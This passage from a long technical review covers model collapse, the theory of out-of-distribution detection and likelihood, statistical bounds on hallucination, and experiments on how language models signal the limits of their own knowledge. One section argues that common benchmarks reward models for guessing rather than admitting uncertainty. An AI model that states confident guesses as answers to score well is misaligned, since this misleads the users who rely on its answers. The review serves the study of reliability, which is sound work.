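One weakness of the experiment is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. Another is that average test error can stay low while rare cases disappear. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

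### The dispute since 2025

Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. According to *Context Collapse*, theorists have proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that when data accumulate, the error doesn't grow without limit even as the share of real data approaches zero. Both claims can be true, because a model that stops improving but never gets worse has collapsed only in the first sense.

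Keeping old data doesn't always prevent collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs distributions that a standard method learns correctly from real data, but on which it quickly collapses once synthetic data accumulate. These cases are artificial, but they show that proofs that keeping old data prevents collapse depend on their assumptions about the data.

Newer work puts more emphasis on fresh real data. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that an outside source changes the long-run outcome if it keeps contributing, however little. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyze a bell curve when real and generated data accumulate together without labels. The expected squared error of the estimated mean shrinks to zero if each batch includes any fixed share of fresh real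 data. Without fresh real data, the error doesn't shrink to zero, but it never exceeds twice its starting value.

How fast the error shrinks depends on the share of each batch that is generated. If that share is less than half, the error falls as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. In Turgeman and Tirer's model with equal batches, halving the error takes about twice as many rounds when less than half of each batch is generated, and about 32 times as many when 90% is. They therefore still see a use for tools that detect synthetic text.

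These proofs concern much simpler models than a large language model trained on web text, and most track overall error. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) instead estimates the chance that a model's coverage of a particular rare group falls below a set fraction of its original share. This measure is more relevant for a rare disease or a language with few speakers.

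## Theory: why a model has no built-in record of where its data ended

If no training document mentions a rare disease, nothing in the finished model records that gap. Several mathematical results show why it is hard to work out afterwards where the data ended, whether from the documents or from the probabilities the model computes. Some of these results concern image models or idealised data and apply only partly to language models.

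### The edge of a finite sample

Suppose a training set consists of the numbers 2, 3 and 7. Whether 5 is inside it depends on the rule we use. If only the training examples count as inside, 5 is outside. If everything between the smallest and largest examples counts, 5 is inside. If everything within a distance of 1 from an example counts, 5 is outside but 2.5 is inside. The data don't determine which rule to use, so someone has to choose what counts as inside.

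Any finite sample, however large, can miss rare subjects by chance. A subject's absence from the sample is evidence that it is rare, but doesn't prove that the source never produces it.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, try to define the edge for language models. They start from the empirical distribution, which gives probability only to the examples in the training set, and define the training support as everything with non-zero probability under it. Taken literally, this support contains only the training examples. Almost every new sentence lies outside it, including the fnurzle prompt that a model handled sensibly. Almost every string of gibberish also lies outside it, so the definition doesn't distinguish new sentences from gibberish.

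Kimuya and colleagues then loosen the definition. For continuous data, they take the support to be the region where the density of training examples exceeds a small threshold, which they say roughly captures the convex hull. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points, so for 2, 3 and 7 it is everything from 2 to 7. But a finite list of points has a density only after smoothing, and the amount of smoothing determines how far the region extends. The region can also differ greatly from the hull. If half the examples are near 0 and half are near 10, the number 5 is inside the hull but can fall below the density threshold because no examples are near it.

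The hull also depends on how we represent the data. If the training examples are −1 and 1, then 0 lies between them, inside the hull. If we instead represent each number x by the pair (x, x²), the examples become (−1, 1) and (1, 1), while 0 becomes (0, 0), which is below the line that joins them and therefore outside the hull. Kimuya and colleagues place their hull in "an appropriate vector space", such as token embeddings, but their definition leaves the choice open.

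In a space with many dimensions, the hull can even exclude ordinary data. If a trillion training points are drawn from a bell-shaped cloud in 768 dimensions, a new point from the same cloud will lie about 28 units from the centre (the square root of 768), where a unit is the standard deviation in any one direction. In the direction of the new point, the furthest training point reaches only about 7 units, so the new point is outside the hull even though it came from the same distribution. Real embeddings probably vary in far fewer independent directions, so their hull would cover more new data, but a point outside it could still come from the same distribution.

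Kimuya and colleagues tested their idea on measurements of a short circuit with diodes. They had a GPT-5.2-class model write a program to generate realistic data. The generated data fitted Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while the real measurements deviated by about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms because each instrument adds its own noise. The model clearly failed to imitate a real experiment, but this failure doesn't show where the hull's edge is. The researchers placed the task outside the hull by reasoning about what textbooks are likely to contain, and a program that calculates current from voltage would produce the same overly perfect fit whether the task was inside or outside the hull.

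### Confidence far from the training data

During training, only the network's predictions on training examples directly affect its weights. Its behavior on other inputs depends on its design and the incidental effects of training. It still produces a prediction for those inputs, because the softmax probabilities must add up to one.

Suppose an image classifier whose only classes are cat and dog gives a picture a score of 2 for cat and 0 for dog. Softmax gives cat a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of −98 and −100 would also give 88%. The classifier can therefore still label a picture of an aeroplane a cat with fairly high confidence, even though it matches neither animal. If the scores grow tenfold, to 20 and 0, the probability of dog falls to about two in a billion.

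For one common family of networks, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this growth is almost unavoidable. A ReLU network computes weighted sums in layers and replaces negative results with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores follow a simple formula:

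f(x) = Vx + a

Here x is the input, V is a table of weights and a is a list of constants. As x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the gap between the scores grows in proportion to α. The network's confidence in one class therefore approaches 100% as the input moves further away. This holds in almost every direction unless two classes have identical rows in V, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a normally trained network.

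Adjusting the output afterwards doesn't solve the problem. If the scores are divided by a temperature of 10, the input must simply be ten times as far away to reach the same confidence. Rejecting uncertain predictions doesn't help either, because these predictions look certain.

Softmax alone doesn't cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so a network with two classes gives each a probability of about 50%. In effect, these networks store the training examples and measure how near an input is to them, which ordinary neural networks don't do.

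The ReLU theorem doesn't carry over directly to transformers. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, but a user can't type a token that is ten times as large. It also requires scores that follow a linear formula within each region, but attention multiplies parts of the input together. Layer normalisation is a further obstacle because it removes differences in scale. It subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by the standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). In the original transformer design, which Kimuya and colleagues describe, it follows every attention and feed-forward step.

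Normalisation limits the length of the final list h, and therefore the gap between two tokens' scores, but this limit can be very high. A normalised list of 4,096 numbers has a length of 64 before any learned rescaling. If the difference between two tokens' own lists has a length of 1, their scores can be up to 64 apart, which is far more than near certainty requires. A transformer can therefore still be extremely confident about unfamiliar input, although this theorem doesn't prove that it will be.

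Images are similarly exempt because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues still found that image classifiers could be confident about noise, so they trained them to give every class equal probability on noise images. The classifiers remained confident about other images close to the noise. The researchers then searched for the nearby image with the most confident prediction and trained on that instead, which greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated kinds of picture. Training can therefore shape what a network does away from its data, as long as someone supplies suitable examples.

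### Why high likelihood doesn't mean that an input is familiar

A classifier estimates which label fits an input, so it may be poorly suited to judging whether the input itself is unusual. A generative model seems better suited because it assigns a likelihood to the input. Language models are generative models, so one might expect them to assign a low likelihood to text unlike their training data.

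Experiments with images cast doubt on this. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. An image model called Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of subjects such as frogs, horses and ships. It then gave a higher likelihood to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to its own training images. Models trained on pictures of clothes likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits. For one of the clothes models, an all-black image had the highest likelihood of any input tested, yet the model never generated one.

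The most probable outcome can still be very rare. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time and a run consists of 100 tosses. All heads is the most probable single sequence, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 runs. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for 13% of runs. About 94% of runs have between 5 and 15 tails.

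These ordinary runs make up the typical set. Formally, a run belongs to the set if its average −log probability per toss is close to the entropy, which is the coin's long-run average. With natural logarithms, this coin's entropy is 0.325. A run with ten tails has exactly that average, while a run of all heads has an average of 0.105 and falls well outside the set. Similarly, a bell-shaped cloud is densest at its centre, but in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the centre.

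### The typicality test and its critics

Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a test. For a batch of M new inputs, they calculate

gap = | average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training set |

and flag the batch if the gap is larger than a threshold. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out data of the familiar kind, so that about 1% of ordinary batches would fail. Unlike a simple cut-off for low likelihood, the test also flags inputs that are too probable. These are some of the results:

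| Model and training data | Unfamiliar data | Flagged, batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test solved the original puzzle of the house numbers, but only with several images at a time. A single image's likelihood varies too much to be reliable, and averaging over a batch reduces that variation. Someone checking one prompt in a chat has no batch to average over, unless they treat the prompt's tokens as the batch.

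Larger batches don't always help. PixelCNN, another image model, gave pictures of letters from the NotMNIST set almost exactly the same spread of likelihoods as its training pictures of clothes. Glow had a similar problem when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on faces and tested it on CIFAR-10. The average likelihood of the CIFAR-10 pictures was closer to that of the training set than the average for new pictures of faces was, so no threshold could have separated the CIFAR-10 pictures from the new faces.

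Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain these failures with a standard formula. If P is the model and Q is the source of the new data, then

average log-likelihood = −KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the new data. The KL term measures how far the new data are from the model. The entropy term measures how varied they are, and low entropy raises the likelihood. Take a perfect model of the biased coin. Runs of the real coin have an average log-likelihood of −32.5, all of it from entropy. A source that always produces 100 heads has no entropy and a KL divergence of 10.5, so its average is −10.5. The model rates the outside source higher because that source is simpler, and better training can't change this.

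The typicality test would detect this source, since −10.5 is far from −32.5, but it would miss a source that always produces the same 90 heads followed by 10 tails. The log-likelihood of that sequence is also −32.5, so the gap stays at zero no matter how many runs the test averages. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object more generally that the test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data.

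They prefer to compare the model with a second one. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood cancels the entropy of the new data, which they suggest explains the strong results of such methods. The choice of second model matters, though. A fair coin gives every sequence of 100 tosses the same log-likelihood, −69.3, so subtracting it changes nothing and all heads still ranks highest. The comparison works only if the second model doesn't fit the unfamiliar data much worse than it fits the training data.

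Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, add that unfamiliar inputs can lie inside a model's typical set. Models such as Glow continuously reshape a single round cloud into the form of the data. If the data consist of two separate groups, such as trousers and trainers, the cloud can't split in two, and a bridge of fairly high likelihood remains between them. In a two-dimensional example, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the data and −4.87 for unfamiliar points between the groups. When the model started with two clouds, the average for the points in between fell to −40.11. The bridge can't be the whole explanation, though, because models trained on a single type of clothing still gave digits a high likelihood.

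Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report another explanation from Zhang and colleagues, who blame poor models because a perfect model would give zero likelihood to anything the training source could never produce. A language model can't do this, since softmax gives every string some probability. Le Lan and Dinh object that the likelihood of continuous data depends on how the data is represented. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is the same everywhere, but the density of its square is nine times as high at 0.01 as at 0.81. This objection is weaker for text, where a model gives each token an actual probability rather than a density.

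The problem with entropy does apply to text. Once a conversation has fallen into a loop, the next repetition is easy to predict, so the text can have a high likelihood per token even if it looks nothing like the documents the model learned from.

### When a detector can learn the boundary

A better method might still succeed where likelihood fails. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any method could. The detector learns only from familiar examples and is then tested on a mixture of familiar and outside inputs in unknown proportions. The paper calls the problem learnable if, as the training sample grows, some method's error approaches the lowest possible error for every pair of familiar and outside sources under consideration.

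Their first impossibility theorem covers the case in which any pair of sources is possible, including overlapping pairs. Suppose both sources produce the prompt "my head hurts" equally often. A detector should accept the prompt if 10% of inputs come from the outside source and reject it if 90% do. The training sample looks the same in both cases, so the detector has no basis for choosing.

Fang and colleagues proved that overlap also causes problems for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of outside inputs. Suppose the training data contain A and B equally often. A detector that ranks A as less familiar than B gets an AUROC of 0.75 if the outside source produces only A, but 0.25 if it produces only B. The training data contain no information about which source the detector will face.

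Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when the sources have separate supports, so that no input can come from both. This happens if the detector's rule comes from a family with a finite VC dimension and at least one rule in that family can accept infinitely many inputs. VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees learning in ordinary classification, but not here, because the detector's training data contains no outside examples that could correct it.

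For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection with separate supports is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet this condition, but there are too many of them for the guarantee to have much practical value. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A detector could learn to accept only the sequences in its training sample, but it would wrongly reject most new ones until that sample covered nearly everything the source produces.

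Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the result for separate supports. They showed that detection is still impossible in general even if the detector can use any rule and collect as many examples as each case needs, with no limit fixed in advance. Suppose the familiar source can produce any number between 0 and 1 except one, and the outside source always produces that number. After a million examples, any number the detector hasn't seen could still be the outside one. Rejecting all unseen numbers would reject almost every new familiar input, but accepting them would also accept the outside number. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that when half the inputs come from outside, no method can guarantee an average error below 25% for all such pairs of sources.

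They also identified extra assumptions that make detection possible:

| Assumption | Learnable with enough data for each case? | One sample size enough for every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate supports only | No | No |
| A gap of known size between the supports | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data have a known maximum spread |
| Separate supports, and one source has a density that changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data have a known maximum spread |
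| Separate supports, and the familiar support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar source has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

For the second row, if outside inputs are always more than a distance τ from any familiar input, the detector can accept every input within τ of a training example. It then rejects all outside inputs, and it accepts more of the familiar data as examples accumulate. Gradual densities help for a related reason. If the density of outside data has to rise slowly from zero at the border, few outside inputs can be close to a familiar one, so a detector with a small radius accepts very few of them.

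If the support is convex, a detector could instead accept everything in the convex hull of the sample. This fails if nearly all the familiar data lie exactly on a circle. The hull of any finite sample is then a polygon that touches the circle only at the sampled points, so the detector rejects almost every new familiar input. Requiring the data to have a density rules this case out, because the data can then no longer concentrate on a curve.

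For text, these assumptions again depend on what counts as near. The size of a gap depends on the embedding, and a useful guarantee requires knowing that size in advance. The gap may also be tiny where it matters most, as with the extra butter in the recipe. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a single detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different methods.

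### Facts that appear only once

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some wrong answers, because a model can be wrong about a familiar kind of question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain such errors statistically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

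An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had shown that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even if its training data contain none. Kalai and colleagues extended the argument by connecting writing to a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. For this task, half the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do the task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| as the number of possible valid statements, they proved that

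share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is small if the model is well calibrated, meaning that the statements above the threshold have about the same total probability under the model as under the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining tends to produce such models.

The proof covers the two ways of misjudging a statement. If an error scores above the threshold, the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If valid statements score below the threshold, a calibrated model must put about as much total probability on statements below the threshold as the training distribution does. There are too few valid statements to account for that much probability at such low values, so most of it has to go to errors.

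The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as in this example about birthdays. Suppose a model knows which people exist but not their birthdays, so it gives all 365 dates equal probability. Every statement then falls just below the threshold, and the model misjudges all the valid statements, which make up half of the test. Each person has one valid date and 364 wrong ones, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

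Real models get some birthdays right, and the number of facts that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how many they are missing. Suppose the data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, implies that about 20% of further mentions from the same source would be of birthdays not yet seen. This holds even if the model reproduces all 200 single mentions correctly, because a source that produces many facts once probably has many others that the sample missed. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong in such a case.

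This estimate applies only to facts that nothing else in the data would help to predict. Errors can also have other causes. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Missing data can't explain the mistake, because the question contains everything needed to answer it. The researchers say the model represents the task badly, much as a straight line can't separate the inside of a circle from the outside.

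A model can avoid false statements despite the bound by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only repeating correct training documents, but either way it would be a poor model of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work that found a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or miss part of what is valid.

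*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a more abstract version, in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must keep producing new valid strings. The algorithm may keep making errors forever, but the paper limits how often they occur. For example, an algorithm that errs at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on never stops making errors, but its error rate falls towards zero. In this setting, algorithms can generate more collections of languages when the permitted error rate is higher.

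### Scoring that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers could train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, is right 10% of the time and scores 64 on average. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first would still score 60 but the second would average only 28.

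Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They think adding a few specialised tests for false statements would achieve little while the better-known tests still reward guessing. Their explanation is plausible, but unlike their account of pretraining, it is an argument about incentives and not a theorem. It doesn't establish how much of a particular model's guessing comes from developers pursuing higher scores.

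### Signals that the proofs allow

In the impossibility theorems, detection is learnable only if its error can approach the lowest possible against every outside source under consideration, including sources designed to defeat it. A detector that catches most of the unfamiliar inputs people actually send, with few false alarms, would fall short of this very high standard but could still be useful. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because real data have helpful properties and because typical cases are easier than the worst ones.

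The theorems also assume that the detector learns from familiar data alone. Developers can often guess some of the unfamiliar input a model will receive and provide examples of it for training, as Hein and colleagues did with noise images. A detector trained this way is not guaranteed to recognize other kinds of unfamiliar input, but it has information that the theorems assume it lacks.

The bound on false statements also does not rule out warning signs. The model that has learned nobody's birthday is almost always wrong, but it gives every date the same low probability, whereas a model that had learned the date would put most of its probability on one day. This sign is imperfect because a model can also put most of its probability on a wrong answer, as LLaMa2-70B may have done with Matthew Perry's university. But DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong answers for Kalai's birthday, so anyone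 who repeated the question would have had good reason to doubt them.

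## Experiments on what models can tell about their own limits

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays, an outward sign that it lacked the knowledge. Researchers have looked for more reliable signs by training models to predict their own success and by examining their activations. Such a signal can exist inside a model without affecting its answers, or affect them even when the model describes its own knowledge wrongly. Most researchers sort questions by whether the model answers correctly, so their results locate the knowledge boundary but not the edge of the training data.

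### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate the probability that they could answer a question, called P(IK) for "I know". An extra output added to the model learned to give this estimate from the question alone. To make the training data, the researchers had the model write 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the ideal estimate was about 67%.

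Good estimates should rank the questions correctly, which AUROC measures, and be calibrated. A calibrated model gets about 70% of questions right when its estimate is 70%. Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions correctly, and estimates 20% for each of those and 10% for each of the others. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its estimates are far too low. The Brier score reflects this error because it averages the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's Brier score is 0.325. Lower is better, and an estimate of 50% every time would score 0.25.

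These results are for the largest model. The broader training covered only the first four kinds of question, so the estimator was not trained on school maths in either case.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, broader training | Brier, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
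| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model was very good at ranking arithmetic problems by how likely it was to solve them, but its estimates were less accurate as probabilities. For the passages, it gave low estimates almost regardless of whether it could find the missing word, and these were less accurate than a constant estimate of 50%. Broader training corrected most of these errors. In school maths, broader training also improved the ranking, but the model went from mostly underestimating its chances to overestimating them.

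The model's original training data contained plenty of arithmetic and code, so these were new only to the part of the model that made the estimates. The experiment therefore tests whether self-assessment carries over to new kinds of question, and provides little evidence about whether a model can recognise a subject that its data never covered.

The estimates depended on more than the wording of the question. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, the model estimated its chance of answering at 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%.

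A model could still do well by learning which questions are hard in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design trained on different data. The first model's average estimate was 46% on questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on questions that only the second did. The second model's averages on the same two groups were 41% and 48%. If both had learned only general difficulty, they would have rated the same group higher. Each model's estimates therefore contain some information specific to that model, but the gaps are only five and seven percentage points, so general difficulty could still explain much of the estimates.

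A high estimate doesn't always mean that the model has the relevant knowledge either. The researchers credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks at random will be right about three times in four, so a correct estimate of its success would be high even if it didn't know what "composite" means.

### Features for known and unknown names

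Kadavath and colleagues had to train their models to produce an estimate. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that models already had. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

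Ferrando and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. Each number is called a feature and corresponds to a fixed direction among the activations. Many features respond to something a person can describe. For each feature, they calculated the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. Some features separated known from unknown names in all four categories, most clearly in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

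Because the labels come from correct answers, the features might reflect how easy a name's facts are to recall rather than whether the name appeared in training. Ferrando and colleagues partly checked this with 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The feature for unknown names was active more often on these titles, and the feature for known names less often. This is consistent with the features tracking exposure to a name, although they acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in earlier text. New songs may also differ from the older ones in fame or wording, so the release date may not be the cause.

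There is better evidence that the models use these features. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect on how often the model refused, but it could make the model invent details. For example, the model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up details about him when the "known" feature was strengthened.

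These changes were about twice the size of the activations, and changes that large could produce behaviour that never occurs naturally. Removing the direction for unknown names is a more convincing test because it adds nothing to the activations. Refusals became much less common after the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in that direction. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

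Part of the mechanism is in the model's attention. When Gemma recalls a fact, some parts of the network, called attention heads, copy information from the name to the place where the answer will appear. These heads give more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this weight even for a known name, so the model retrieved less about it.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had not been trained to refuse. The features' effect on the chat model suggests that later training connected refusal to an existing signal for recognising names.

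### How a familiar name leads to an invention

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, declining to answer seems to be the default. Features linked to the assistant role directly activate features that represent being unable to answer. Names in general also activate features that represent an unfamiliar name. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him suppress this default, and the model answers.

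This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the fact the user wants. Suppose someone asks for the title of a paper by a researcher whose name appears often in the training data, but mostly in news reports and conference programmes. The name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal, so the model has to produce a title, and softmax spreads the probability over words that suit the researcher's field. The result may be a plausible made-up title or a real paper by someone else. Once the first few words are in place, the rest of the title can be easy to predict, so the answer looks as confident as a correct one.

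In one traced case, Claude 3.5 Haiku invented an answer about an author's papers, apparently because it recognised the name. This evidence comes from selected examples in a single model, so it doesn't show what share of false answers arise this way. The mechanism would explain why a famous person can be a riskier subject than an invented one. LLaMa2-70B's false details about Matthew Perry are consistent with this mechanism, but nobody has traced them inside that model.

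A model can also answer wrongly when its activations contain a usable sign of uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues examined an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, looking at its activations after the question but before the answer and excluding cases where the model declined to answer. One feature distinguished later right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation" in a report on the cause of a fire.

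### Training a model to abstain

If the activations contain a signal that the model doesn't act on, further training might teach it to. The usual method is to have a model answer many questions, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and train it on the result. But some right answers are lucky guesses, and some wrong ones are mistakes on subjects the model has learned well.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, used a probe to remove doubtful examples. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Theirs learned from 10,000 trivia questions to separate those the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. If x is the list of activations at the end of a question, and w and b are the weights and constant that the probe has learned, then

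d(x) = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

is the distance from x to the probe's dividing line. A large positive value predicts a right answer and a large negative one a wrong answer. Near zero, the two kinds of question overlap. Among the tenth of questions closest to the line, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so it did little better than guessing where a clear signal would help most.

The researchers kept only the 25% of training questions furthest from the line. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B to answer questions on one side of it and abstain from those on the other, then scored both behaviours together on a scale of 0 to 100. On trivia, Llama scored 77.1, versus 74.4 when the training questions were sorted only by whether the answer was right. Llama gained about five points on three other sets of questions. Qwen gained 2.6 points on trivia but less than one point on two of the other sets.

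An and colleagues call these other question sets out-of-distribution because the probe and the abstention training used only trivia. The questions come from search engines, science exams and a collection of difficult facts, and could all cover subjects in the models' original training data. The probe's labels mark which answers are correct, so much of its success could come from recognizing topics or styles of question that are hard for most models. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models shows how one could check this.

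Training a model to abstain can also reduce the number of correct answers it gives. In one test, the researchers gave Llama documents that contained the answer. Without the new training, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly and 28.8% wrongly. With the best-scoring version of the new method, which reads the activations after the model has drafted an answer, it answered 55.8% correctly and 9.2% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 35%. That is about 20 fewer wrong answers and 15 fewer correct ones per 100 questions. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

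An and colleagues also tested the trained models on questions that have no correct answer. One version of Qwen abstained on 94.5% of questions about invented entities, but on only 67.6% of questions with a false premise about familiar things. They suggest that familiar subjects give the model an illusion of knowledge, which would match the account of familiar names. The pattern is not fully consistent, since Qwen with the ordinary abstention training declined slightly fewer questions about invented entities (78.2%) than inherently unanswerable ones about the real world (82.6%). These tests also contain no answerable questions, so a model that refused every question would score 100%.

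### Searching for the boundary

Abstention training needs questions with known answers. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) tried to find the boundary of a model's knowledge without such questions by having one model question another. GLM-4-9B wrote the questions, and smaller models such as ChatGLM3-6B answered them. The system received a reward equal to the change in entropy between one answer and the next, because Wang and Lu expected entropy to change sharply at the boundary. A question counted as inside the boundary if its answer had an entropy of 40 or less, and outside if the entropy was 170 or more. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 answers fell in between, which Wang and Lu interpret as a narrow zone of doubt.

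Their own examples suggest a simpler explanation, that questions score higher when they can be answered in many different ways. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" scored 27, while "Are there limits to human creativity?" scored 211 and fell outside the boundary. "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" also fell outside it, though a model can answer that question well.

Answer length probably matters too. The paper's formula gives the entropy of a single next-token choice, which can't exceed about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Scores such as 27 and 211 must therefore be totals over many tokens, so an essay will tend to score higher than the name of a treaty. The gap between 40 and 170 may mostly separate short factual answers from long discussions. The labels don't identify training data or correct answers, and a confident falsehood would count as inside the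 boundary.

Park (2025), in *Does This Look Familiar to You?*, used labels that are closer to the training data. The familiar documents described well-known events, people and companies from before a model's release, and the unfamiliar ones covered distinctive events, new films and scientific papers from after it. For each document, Park calculated the cosine similarity between the activations in each layer and those in the final layer, then trained a small neural network to classify documents from these similarities. The average similarities followed a similar pattern across layers in both groups but at different levels, and the two groups overlapped only partly when plotted.

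The differences the classifier found affected the results of further training. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 72.7 on a reading test before further training, 78.4 after training on material the classifier labelled unfamiliar, and 62.9 after training on material it labelled familiar. But on news summaries, models trained on familiar material did better.

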